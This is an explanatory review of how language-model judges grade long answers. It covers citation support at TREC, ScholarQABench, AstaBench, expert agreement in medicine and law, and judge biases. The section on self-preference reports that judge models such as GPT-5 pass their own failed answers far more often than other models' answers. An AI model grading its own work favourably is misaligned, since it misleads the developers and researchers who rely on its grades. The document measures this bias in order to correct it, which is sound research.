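For example, one answer said that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gave both ages, but the assessor marked it as giving no support. In another case, the assessor marked a passage as fully supporting a sentence about Harry Styles, although the passage did not mention him. GPT-4o graded both correctly.

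These mistakes suggest different remedies, neither of which Thakur and colleagues tested. Splitting a long sentence into separate claims might stop a judge from skipping the end, and an assessor could highlight the supporting words before choosing a label.

### A newer judge in 2025

For TREC 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues used GPT-OSS 120B to judge citation support and compared its grades with those of NIST's assessors on 17 of the longer questions introduced that year. The labels and formulas were the same, and both the model and the assessors again graded only the first citation.

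The newer judge was also lenient. Across the 55 systems that both the judge and the assessors graded, weighted citation recall averaged about 0.55 from the judge and 0.42 from the assessors. The gap varied widely between systems. One system scored 0.78 from the assessors and 0.82 from the judge, while another scored 0.48 from the assessors and 0.79 from the judge, which moved it from 17th place to 6th. Subtracting a fixed amount from the judge's scores would therefore not make them match the assessors'.

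Upadhyay and colleagues consider the judge a reliable surrogate for ranking systems. Their published scores give a Kendall's tau of about 0.84 for weighted recall, across systems with human scores from 0.04 to 0.84. As with key facts, agreement was weaker among systems with similar scores. Tau is about 0.52 for the 25 systems with human scores between 0.34 and 0.49.

The 2025 results also show why support should not be the only measure. The system with the highest human score for support, 0.84, ranked last of 20 on key facts, with a strict vital recall of 0.06. The system that ranked first on key facts, with a recall of 0.39, scored only 0.36 for support.

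### ScholarQABench

Some benchmarks therefore measure citation support alongside other qualities. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, introduced ScholarQABench to test systems that answer questions from scientific papers. It has 2,967 questions written by experts and gives up to three separate scores, depending on the data set:

- **Correctness** is agreement with a reference answer or an expert's rubric. Some of the data sets use the share of correct yes-or-no answers or the word-matching score ROUGE-L instead of a language model.
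- **Citation F1** combines citation precision and recall.
- **Writing quality** is the average of scores from 1 to 5 for organisation, relevance and coverage. The judge is Prometheus v2, an open model trained for grading.

The table compares three systems that use GPT-4o. The first two scores are for computer science questions, and the last is for questions from several fields.

| System | Correctness | Citation F1 | Writing quality |
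|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a search | 45.0 | 0.1 | 4.01 |
| PaperQA2, a literature search system | 45.6 | 48.0 | 3.82 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 | 4.51 |

GPT-4o on its own nearly matched PaperQA2 on correctness and beat it on writing quality, but its citations were almost useless. On computer science questions, 79% of the papers it cited did not exist.

However, the scores partly overlap. On the computer science questions, the experts' required points make up only 60% of the "correctness" score. The other 40% is for general qualities, including length and citations, so good citations can also raise a system's correctness score.

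ScholarQABench also defines citation precision more strictly than TREC. A citation must be necessary as well as support the statement, so a redundant source lowers the score. Its citation recall covers only statements that need a citation. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that grading each sentence separately may be too harsh, because a citation in a neighbouring sentence often supports a sentence without one. Other researchers still use the benchmark's separate scores, for example in *SciAtlas* (2026), a project that organises scientific knowledge for AI research systems.

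### Its successor and the cost of averaging

*AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research agents, includes a successor called ScholarQA-CS2. It has 100 test questions, based on real requests from users about computer science. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which uses the benchmark to test a research model, its four scores are called rubric score, answer precision, citation precision and citation recall. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, calculates them as follows:

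- **Rubric score:** the share of the required points that the answer covers.
- **Answer precision:** the share of paragraphs that directly address the question.
- **Citation precision:** the share of citations that fully or partly support their claims.
- **Citation recall:** the share of claims that their citations fully support.

Answer precision measures relevance, so a false paragraph still counts if it addresses the question. According to *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), the metric exists because research systems go off topic more often than they invent facts.

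If each sentence counts as one claim, switching from TREC's definitions to these raises the norovirus answer's citation precision from 0.75 to 1, because a partly supporting citation gets full credit. Citation recall falls from 0.5 to 0.33, because a partly supported claim gets no credit. Scores from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable, even when they have the same name.

The judge also needs the text of the source. Under the standard rules, a system that provides only a title can get half credit. Researchers testing DR Tulu instead downloaded the web pages for systems that supplied only URLs, so the judge had more to check.

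The final score is the average of the four scores, so strong citations can make up for missing content. An answer consisting of one relevant, well-cited sentence that covered none of the required points would score (0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4, or 75%. That is higher than the 67.3% that Perplexity's research system scored on AstaBench.

Hwang and colleagues tested the citation scores by having 15 researchers in AI and language processing grade 80 claims. The researchers agreed with the judge on whether a claim was fully supported 69% of the time, and on whether a citation supported its claim 75% of the time. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge rated a claim as fully supported and the researcher did not.

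Confusing claims from one commercial system, Elicit, caused some of the disagreement. Without them, agreement rose to 75% and 81%. In a separate comparison of six systems, the benchmark ranked Elicit second while experts ranked it fifth. Hwang and colleagues suggest that putting all the reports in a common format may have made Elicit's look worse to the experts.

In an earlier test, the experts chose which claims to check. They agreed with the judge's comparisons of citation recall 63% of the time when grading reports on questions near their own field, but 53% of the time when they had written the questions themselves, on subjects they knew very well. Hwang and colleagues think experts with deeper knowledge expect more thorough support, though the comparison covers only 60 pairs of reports in one group and 75 in the other.

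A program can do part of this checking without a language model as judge. *ResearchQA* (2026) requires a system to quote the passage behind each claim, and a program checks whether the quotation appears in the cited paper. *ResearchQA* reports the result separately from a language model's grades for accuracy and completeness, so the judge's errors cannot obscure it. The check catches invented quotations but not genuine ones that fail to support the claim.

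### When a key fact needs a supporting citation

TREC's RAGTIME track combines key-fact recall with citation support more strictly. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, a key fact counts only if each document cited for the sentence fully supports it. In the norovirus answer, the sentence about handwashing contains one of the three key facts, but the page it cites does not mention alcohol gel. The support is partial, so the fact no longer counts and key-fact recall falls from one third to zero.

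Under this rule, good citations cannot make up for missing facts, as they can in an average. The rule also discourages unnecessary citations, because one weak source can cancel the credit for a fact that another source fully supports. But it can also penalise good writing that combines sources. If one page recommended soap and another explained that gel does not work, a sentence citing both would count as unsupported, even though the two pages together support all of it.

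The rule makes key-fact scores depend on two sets of judgments, one of which was incomplete in 2025. A technical error left 7,961 of the track's 25,032 pairs of sentence and document without a human label, so GPT-5 Mini labelled them instead. On 1,000 pairs that people had also graded, its precision and recall were both about 0.81. The organisers say this is similar to the agreement they found when they rechecked a small sample of the assessors' work.

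The filled-in labels strongly affected the citation-support rankings. The published ranking had a tau of 0.91 with a ranking that counted every missing label as "not supported", but only 0.48 with one that counted them all as "supported". The organisers conclude that GPT-5 Mini was very strict, so not every judge is lenient about citations.

A fully automatic version of the evaluation, with Llama 3 70B as the judge, gave much higher scores. One system scored 0.96 for citation support with that judge and 0.56 with the mostly human labels. The best key-fact recall was about 0.50 in the automatic version and 0.23 in the human one. Tau between the automatic and human rankings was 0.66 for citation support and 0.55 for key-fact recall.

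The mostly human labels do not support the organisers' claim that citation accuracy is becoming a solved problem for systems that include reasonable checks. The best system reached only 0.64 with those labels, which is not close to solved even if GPT-5 Mini's strictness lowered the figure. The claim does fit the automatic scores, many of which are above 0.9.

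## How closely judges match doctors, lawyers and other specialists

The TREC comparisons relied on NIST's general assessors. How well specialists agree with a judge depends heavily on the criterion. *Healthier LLMs* shows this by having one judge and two expert reviewers grade the same 100 answers on the same four criteria.

### Four criteria for public health answers

The questions came from PubHealthBench, a test based on 687 documents of UK government guidance. For each question, the reviewers and the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, compared the answer with a single relevant passage of guidance. They decided whether it met these criteria:

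- **Faithfulness:** The answer adds no claims, advice or information that the passage lacks.
- **Completeness:** It includes all the key points and recommendations from the guidance that the question calls for.
- **Factual consistency:** The parts that relate to the guidance are accurate and keep its intended meaning.
- **Clarity:** It makes its main point clearly and is grammatical, focused and easy to follow.

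The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pair of graders.

| Criterion | Reviewer 1 and reviewer 2 | Judge and reviewer 1 | Judge and reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Completeness | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Factual consistency | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

With only 100 answers, the 95% intervals extend up to about 0.2 either way. On faithfulness, the judge agreed with each reviewer at least as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. On factual consistency, both intervals for the judge's agreement with the reviewers include zero, so that agreement may be no better than chance.

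Faithfulness grades may be easier to reproduce because a grader only has to compare two texts. If the guidance passage contains only the three norovirus key facts, the answer's statement that most people recover within two or three days fails on faithfulness, although it is true. The grader needs no medical knowledge to see that the passage doesn't mention recovery.

Factual consistency takes more interpretation because the grader has to decide which parts of the answer relate to the guidance, what the guidance means and whether the answer preserves that meaning. Two graders could disagree, for example, about whether "wait two days" means the same as the 48-hour rule. Graders can also put the same mistake under different criteria. "You can return 24 hours after symptoms stop" both contradicts the guidance and makes a claim that the guidance does not contain.

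The mix of good and bad answers may also affect kappa. By the judge's count, even the larger models met the faithfulness criterion only about half to two thirds of the time, so the graders saw many examples of both grades. If factual errors were much rarer, a few verdicts could have lowered kappa a great deal. That cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the reviewers reached a kappa of 0.46 on the same answers.

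Agreement was high on faithfulness, the judge's most reliable criterion, but faithfulness does not measure whether an answer is true. The models had received up to 15 passages of guidance, while the judge saw only one, so it could fail an answer that correctly used a different official passage. The judge was least reliable on the criterion that comes closest to measuring truth, so the researchers based their main conclusions about these answers on faithfulness and completeness.

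The clarity results also show that it is risky to validate a judge against one expert. The kappa would have been 0.61 with only reviewer 2 and 0.26 with only reviewer 1.

### Physicians and HealthBench

General criteria such as "factually consistent" leave much to the grader's judgment. For HealthBench, physicians instead wrote separate criteria for each of its 5,000 health conversations, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. In two examples given by Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) in *Does the Citation Matter?*, an answer earns 7 points for saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

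OpenAI's validation compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians'. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians made 60,896 yes-or-no judgments on 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a response and a criterion. Most cases had two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them all. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 0.709, where guessing would give about 0.5. The model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

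Disagreement among the physicians limits this score, because when two physicians disagree, any verdict contradicts one of them. A rough calculation from the published rates puts the limit at about 0.86, which a judge could reach by siding with the physicians whenever they agreed and answering "not met" whenever they disagreed. GPT-4.1 therefore had room to improve even with these graders, although Borgohain and Mariathas argue that its score reflects the physicians' disagreement more than a weakness of the model.

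The validation also covered only 34 "consensus criteria", which recur across many conversations. HealthBench has more than 48,000 criteria, most of them specific to one conversation, and the figure of 0.709 doesn't measure how well a judge applies those. A judge might do better on them because they spell out the expected fact, or worse because they require more specialised knowledge.

Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on a random sample of 3,000 physician-graded examples. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 0.707, compared with 0.681 between physicians. This confirms the original calculation, but it is not independent evidence, because it used the same model and the same physicians' grades. This kind of average also cannot show whether GPT-4.1 favours answers from OpenAI's own models.

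The researchers then used GPT-4.1 to grade the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, which earned 38.2% of the available points. However, their coders had no clinical training, so the researchers relied on the earlier validation, which used a different kind of text.

### Law and finance

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) applied the same design to law and finance. Its 182 professional contributors wrote 1,100 tasks based on their own work or on questions from clients. The legal contributors had law degrees, and those in finance had a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience.

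For each task, an expert wrote 10 to 30 criteria, each stating one requirement that a grader could mark as met or not met. The expert placed each criterion in one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", then chose a weight within that level. A second expert reviewed the criteria, and software checked for badly formed ones. Finally, an independent expert assessed each criterion and marked 93.9% of them as valid.

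It is easier to agree that a requirement is reasonable than to agree that an answer meets it. Two experts and three judges graded responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every criterion for 101 tasks.

| Grader | Kappa with experts | Macro-F1 with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

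The two OpenAI judges matched the experts about as well as the experts matched each other. The judges scored slightly higher on kappa and the experts slightly higher on macro-F1, so the table doesn't show that either is better. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini for the benchmark because it cost less.

Both experts and judges agreed more closely on PRBench than on HealthBench, where the published rates imply a kappa of a little under 0.4 between physicians. More specific criteria may explain the difference, since PRBench required every criterion to contain all the information a grader needs. But the two benchmarks also differed in their subjects, experts and answers.

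A rubric written by experts can make a model's grades reflect what a legal answer leaves out. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had legal experts write criteria for 850 practical questions. In one Chinese example, a divorced couple who still lived together disputed some lottery winnings. Without a rubric, the judge model gave an answer 76.5 points out of 80. With the rubric, it gave the same answer 49, because the answer omitted the couple's reason for divorcing, part of the analysis of a receipt and a relevant article of the law. The lower score is easier to defend, but a single example chosen by the researchers can't show how often a rubric makes such a difference.

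### Scoring each answer or comparing two

A rubric may still miss what specialists value. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 51 practising lawyers grade answers to 30 tasks from commercial legal work, such as revising an indemnification clause. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers, with instructions to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and judgment.

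Each lawyer either scored a task's three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. Yang and colleagues then checked how well each method recovered the intended order.

| Measure | Rubric | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single judgments that favoured the better level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

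The rank correlations make the gap look larger than it was for any one lawyer. They combine the judgments of about 17 lawyers per task, which removes much of the random error. If each lawyer independently chooses the better answer 67% of the time, the majority of 17 will be right more than 90% of the time. The correlation also covers only three levels, so swapping two neighbouring levels reduces it from 1 to 0.5.

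Length explains part of the lawyers' success with direct comparison. The better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues collected another 300 comparisons after reversing which answer was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without the advantage associated with length, the lawyers would have favoured the better level about 56% of the time, barely more than with the rubric. This may be too pessimistic about direct comparison, because a legal answer that covers more exceptions has to be longer, and length may also have affected the rubric scores.

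The rubrics may also have been a poor fit for these answers. When the researchers compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. If a rubric gives credit for mentioning a clause, a careful analysis and a passing mention score the same. The experiment therefore shows only that these rubrics were weak at detecting these differences, not that rubrics are weak in general.

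All eight language models that Yang and colleagues tested also favoured the better level more often when they compared answers than when they scored them. But the average correlation between GPT-5.4's ordering of the levels and the lawyers' was only 0.20 with rubrics and 0.38 with comparisons. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini came closer to the lawyers, with 0.24 and 0.61. The rubric correlations are low partly because the lawyers' own rubric orderings were so noisy that no judge could match them closely.

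GPT-5.4's deductions cancelled out much of the extra credit that better answers earned. Removing them made its rubric scores considerably more accurate, while removing the lawyers' deductions made little difference.

Judges are still unreliable when they directly compare answers that are close in quality. *LFQA-E* contains 7,323 comparisons of long answers in English and Chinese, on 15 subjects including medicine, law and engineering. It pairs similar answers, such as exam answers with nearly equal marks. Two annotators with relevant training checked each pair against a reference answer and chose the more complete and accurate answer of the two, or called a tie. Their agreement was about 0.65 (kappa).

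Three other people with doctorates matched these labels 79.9% of the time. The best model in the main comparison, o1-mini, matched them 60.9% of the time, and GPT-5 matched 62.5% in a separate test. Models had particular trouble with ties. Even GPT-4o, which recognised them most often, identified only 9.2% of the English ties and 14.6% of the Chinese ones. The researchers read two models' explanations and found that most errors came from misidentifying the key points or failing to penalise irrelevant and incorrect material.

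The same researchers ran several judges on the older expert comparisons by Xu and colleagues. GPT-5 agreed with the experts 68.9% of the time, about as often as always choosing the longer answer did in the original study. The much smaller Qwen2.5-32B agreed 74.2% of the time. The set is too small to rank the two models, but the result suggests that a newer or larger model won't necessarily be closer to the experts. The tests included no model released after GPT-5, so newer judges could do better.

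### Why a grade also needs reasons

In *SoK*, a review of legal grading published in October, Nagl (2026) objects to treating agreement with human graders as the goal. Researchers usually regard an automatic grader as a way to predict the human grade. But in examination law, a grade applies a stated standard to an answer that may legitimately differ from the model solution, so it needs a justification that the candidate can understand and challenge.

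A language model judge could agree with examiners on most exams and still break their grading rules on the unusual ones. The main example of such rules comes from German law, where an examiner must not mark a defensible and well-argued solution as wrong, must not penalise the same error twice and must give the essential reasons for the grade.

Suppose an exam awards four points for question A and six for question B, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate argues convincingly that the answer is no, and stops. Under a rubric with a fixed total of ten points, this candidate can get at most 40%. If the judge leaves B out of the total, the candidate can get full marks for much less work than everyone else. The examiner has to choose a fair rule, and can't derive one from agreement statistics on ordinary exams. Nagl found no study that had tested a judge on alternative solutions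 like this.

Having the judge write an explanation only partly answers the objection. Nagl proposes that the judge give a verdict and quote a passage for each criterion, but acknowledges that a quotation shows where the judge looked, not whether the answer meets the criterion. The quotation still gives the examiner a specific passage to check.

The review also collects agreement figures, which show how much specific guidance can help. When GPT-5 graded German public-law exams, its weighted kappa with the human grades was 0.58 without guidance and 0.91 with a sample solution and a marking scheme. On criminal-law exams, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.60. However, the public-law result comes from only 16 scripts, and the same additions lowered the agreement of the newer GPT-5.1.

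Comparisons with the agreement between experts are often uneven, as these three studies from the review show.

| Task | Judge and experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|
| US legal research, yes-or-no criteria | Kappa of 0.71–0.73 with the majority of three lawyers | Kappa of 0.64 between two lawyers |
| German case solutions | Correlation of 0.76 with the mean of three graders | Reliability of 0.63 for a single grader |
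| Chinese practical questions (PLawBench) | Correlation of 0.72–0.86 with a panel of experts | Correlation of 0.84–0.88 between one expert and the mean |

The first two rows favour the judge, because only the judge was compared with a majority or a mean. The last row is a fairer comparison, and there the judge tended to do slightly worse than the experts.

A language-model judge's grades can correlate highly with experts' grades and still be wrong in ways that matter. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, models wrote three judgments for an exam that qualifies people for the public-procurement appeals board. The examination committee failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. A language-model judge that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90. Nagl concludes that the evidence supports using such judges for practice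 feedback, benchmarks and assisting examiners, but not for replacing examiners when the grade counts.

### Why physicians disagree

Some disagreement between experts comes from consistently strict or lenient graders, and some from vague criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas found that neither explained much of the disagreement on HealthBench. They divided the variation in the physicians' verdicts into three parts:

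- Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4%.
- Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%.
- The remaining 81.8% came from the individual case.

The 81.8% figure overstates how much the physicians disagreed, because it also includes real differences between answers, such as when two physicians agree that one response meets a criterion and another doesn't. The published disagreement rate implies that such differences make up a little over a quarter of the figure.

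A separate analysis of the physicians' disagreements still suggests that they depend mainly on the individual case. The criterion being applied explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. No two medical specialties differed significantly. Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so retraining a few strict graders would have changed very little.

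Missing information had the clearest influence on disagreement. For some of the conversations, physicians had already recorded whether the question involved uncertainty and whether more information could have resolved it. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across the resulting groups.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
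| None | 13.2% | – |
| Only true medical ambiguity | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

True ambiguity made no measurable difference to agreement among physicians, perhaps because they easily agree that a good answer should admit that the evidence is unsettled. When information is missing, however, each physician may fill the gap differently. For example, the norovirus question does not say whether the person asking is a cook, so physicians may disagree about an answer that leaves out the warning about food.

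This suggests that adding the missing details to the question before anyone grades the answers could reduce disagreement. But the type of uncertainty explained only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and the comparison did not adjust for which criterion the physicians were grading.

Most of the disagreement remains unexplained, and some of it may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate real differences of opinion from grades the same physician might change on another day. In one study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who reviewed borderline cases a second time gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

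### Two readings of one rule

In law, experts can also disagree because a grading rule is unclear. The Thai bar-exam answer that received 1, 7 and 8 points comes from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, which traced most of the disagreement it found to one gap in the official grading rules.

Three trained examiners graded 15 answers, five to each of three questions. Both the examiners and the judges had the question, the model answer and the grading rules, which combine the correctness of the conclusion with the quality of the reasoning. A correct conclusion with "unusable" reasoning gets 0 to 1 point out of 10, while one with "good" reasoning gets 7 to 8. The rules leave unclear which range applies when a candidate reaches the right conclusion but omits the section of the law that decides the case.

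Three of the answers, all to a question about company directors, had this fault. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The table shows how this affected Krippendorff's alpha, with figures for the study's three main judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Question | Alpha among examiners | Alpha among three judges |
|---|---|---|
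| Liability of partners | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Authority of company directors | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| Decisions of a shareholders' meeting | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| All 15 answers | 0.36 | 0.77 |

Without the three disputed answers, the examiners' alpha was 0.73 and the judges' was 0.79, so the overall gap came almost entirely from one unclear rule. All three judges mentioned the missing section in their explanations of every disputed grade, but they treated it as a less serious fault than the strict examiner did.

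The researchers then extended the test to 26 judges of different sizes from different companies. On the disputed answers, 22 had average scores in or near the range of the two more lenient examiners, and three fell between the lenient and strict readings. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.33, but did not consistently score in that examiner's range, so none of the 26 reproduced the minority reading.

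Averages from 5 to 8 count as "in or near" the lenient range, although the lenient examiners' scores started at 6. The three main judges averaged about 6, at the bottom of that range, and often described the reasoning as "acceptable" where the examiners had called it "good". Some judges' scores may therefore reflect a compromise between the examiners' views rather than the majority's reading. The evidence also comes from only three answers and one dissenting examiner. The two lenient examiners were a majority of this panel, but they may not represent most Thai examiners.

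### What a judge that follows the majority leaves out

Choosing the judge that agrees best with a panel favours the majority's reading of the grading rule. Suppose three experts agree on 80 of 100 answers. On the other 20, two pass the answer and one fails it because of a different reading of the rule. A judge that perfectly follows the majority's reading will agree with the panel more often than one that perfectly follows the minority's.

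| Judge | Agreement with the majority | Average agreement with the three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the majority's reading | 100% | 93% |
| Follows the minority's reading | 80% | 87% |

A researcher using either measure would choose the first judge, even though both judges consistently apply a defensible reading. If most other researchers make the same choice, their judges will also agree with one another on the disputed answers, and that agreement may look like confirmation. Combining several such judges will not restore the minority's reading.

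Losing the minority view is harmless when the minority is wrong. If two reviewers know the British 48-hour rule and a third has misread it, a good judge should follow the two. The loss matters more when the dissent reflects a different but legitimate standard, such as Alexandria's 24-hour wait for most workers. A single verdict of "incorrect" then hides that a competent expert elsewhere would have passed the answer. On a bar exam, the choice between two readings can decide whether an answer gets 1 point or 8.

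A judge chosen in this way also doesn't show which grades are disputed. A score of 6 for one of the Thai answers looks like any other 6, although no examiner considered the answer average. Researchers who keep each expert's grades can report agreement separately for the disputed answers and have a person grade similar ones.

If the disagreement comes from the rule, the people responsible for the Thai grading rules could settle it by specifying how many points to deduct for omitting a decisive section. The examiners and the judges would then have the same instruction, and any remaining disagreement would be better evidence of how well the judges grade.

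## Systematic judge errors and what corrects them

A judge's random mistakes mostly cancel out over many answers, but systematic errors favour certain answers, such as long ones or the judge's own. Grading more answers does not remove systematic errors and makes the wrong result look more certain.

### Run-to-run variation and prompts

Random error is easiest to see when one judge grades the same answer twice and gives different scores. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five judges score a sample of items three times each. The table shows how often two runs of the same judge disagreed.

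| Judge | News summaries, scored 1 to 5 | HealthBench criteria, met or not met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.6% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.6% | 8.6% |

Averaging several runs reduces variation between runs, but it doesn't correct an error the judge makes every time. In a preliminary check, Haiku correctly explained that a reply failed a criterion against asking follow-up questions, then marked the criterion as met. Haiku ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly repeatable, so a second run would probably have repeated the mistake.

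Changing the prompt also changes the scores, raising them with some judges and lowering them with others. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) collected over a million scores from four open models, using nine kinds of prompt and texts in 27 languages. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, and the kind of prompt explained 1.2%. Differences in how the judges responded to the prompts explained another 5.6%. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered the average Aya Expanse gave by 0.32, although both graded the same texts. A prompt that improves one judge therefore needs to be tested again before it is used with another.

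### Length and order

*LFQA-HP-1M* contains 1.3 million human choices between two long answers, many inferred from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. The researchers sampled 5,074 pairs and scored every answer on nine features, including completeness, coherence, grammar and factuality. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the human choice from the differences between the two answers' scores.

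| Method | Agreement with the human choice |
|---|---|
| Linear model with nine features | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o with definitions of the features | 69.8% |

With about 1,400 test pairs, these differences are within the margin of error. The linear model still relied on language models to score coherence and completeness, the two features with the largest weights. It learned from human choices how much each feature should count. The three judges had no such training, and all are older than the leading models of late 2026.

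When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it chose the longer answer 248 times and the shorter one 171 times. It therefore picked the longer answer in 77 more pairs than people did, about 6% of all pairs. The excess was 64 pairs for Gemini and 33 for Llama. Length may also affect grades when a judge scores answers one at a time, as it seems to for key-fact recall.

Order effects arise only when a judge compares two answers. Swapping the answers lowered Gemini's accuracy by 2.0 percentage points and Llama's by 1.7, and raised GPT-4o's by 0.5. The effect on individual verdicts could be much larger, because a judge that changes 100 right verdicts to wrong and 100 wrong ones to right keeps the same accuracy. The usual remedy is to have the judge compare each pair in both orders and call a tie if its verdicts conflict.

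Comparing answers can also produce circular preferences, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This happened in 4.7% of the researchers' tests with GPT-4o, 12.2% with Llama and 15.3% with Gemini. Grading each answer separately avoids both problems, but every score then depends on how strict the judge is, an effect that largely cancels out in a direct comparison.

### Self-preference under a rubric

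A judge may favour answers written by itself or a related model. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether a rubric prevents this by asking about specific requirements rather than overall quality. They used criteria that a program can check, so they knew the right verdict in every case.

Some criteria came from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". Others came from LiveCodeBench, where the judge decided whether a program would pass each of 5,685 tests. Twelve models wrote answers and judged all the answers, including their own.

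Pombal and colleagues counted how often a judge passed criteria that an answer had failed. They divided the rate for the judge's own answers by its average rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and 1.5 means the judge is 50% more likely to pass a failed criterion when the answer is its own. The table gives some of these ratios with their 95% intervals.

| Judge | Written instructions | Software tests |
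|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) |

Only two of the twelve judges had a self-preference ratio clearly above 1 on written instructions, but eight did on software tests. Precise criteria therefore do not prevent self-preference, though its size varies widely with the judge and the task.

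GPT-5's ratio was as high as 20 partly because it rarely misjudged other models' programs; 97% of its verdicts were right. Its own failures may also have been harder to detect. When Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. But they measured difficulty by how often all twelve judges erred, which doesn't capture a misunderstanding peculiar to GPT-5. A model that writes a faulty program because it misreads the task may misread it again as a judge, which would inflate its score just as favouritism would.

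No program can check HealthBench's criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large models as the reference. After adjusting for each judge's general strictness, they found that the small model Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by nearly 11 points out of 100, and GPT-5 by 4.6. Few people would choose Gemma 3 4B as a judge, but an error of 4.6 points could change the order of leading models. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from checkable criteria because the reference came from other models rather than physicians. GPT-5 may have recognised some real merits that the five models missed.

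Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they applied a rubric. In HealthBench, it was stronger on criteria that deduct points and criteria about communication or emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. Grading one criterion per call, which can reduce the halo effect, slightly increased self-preference on written instructions.

The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a different model family than the systems under test. This is difficult when a benchmark compares the leading models from every major company, so many developers use a panel of judges instead.

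### What a panel of judges can remove

A panel can outvote an error that only one member makes. As with the three experts in the earlier example, a majority of three judges that are each right 80% of the time is right about 90% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time if they all make the same mistakes.

Self-preference is partly the first kind of error, because each judge favours different answers. Pombal and colleagues combined the largest judge from each of five families. Self-preference fell or stayed the same for every member, though some remained, and accuracy rose or stayed the same.

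Errors that several judges share are harder to remove. Statisticians describe the loss by calculating how many independent judges would give an equally stable average:

> effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another, using items that had each been labelled by 100 people. The result was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

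Kohli's panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items in the main data set, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other data sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items. Better voting rules closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that the human majority rejected.

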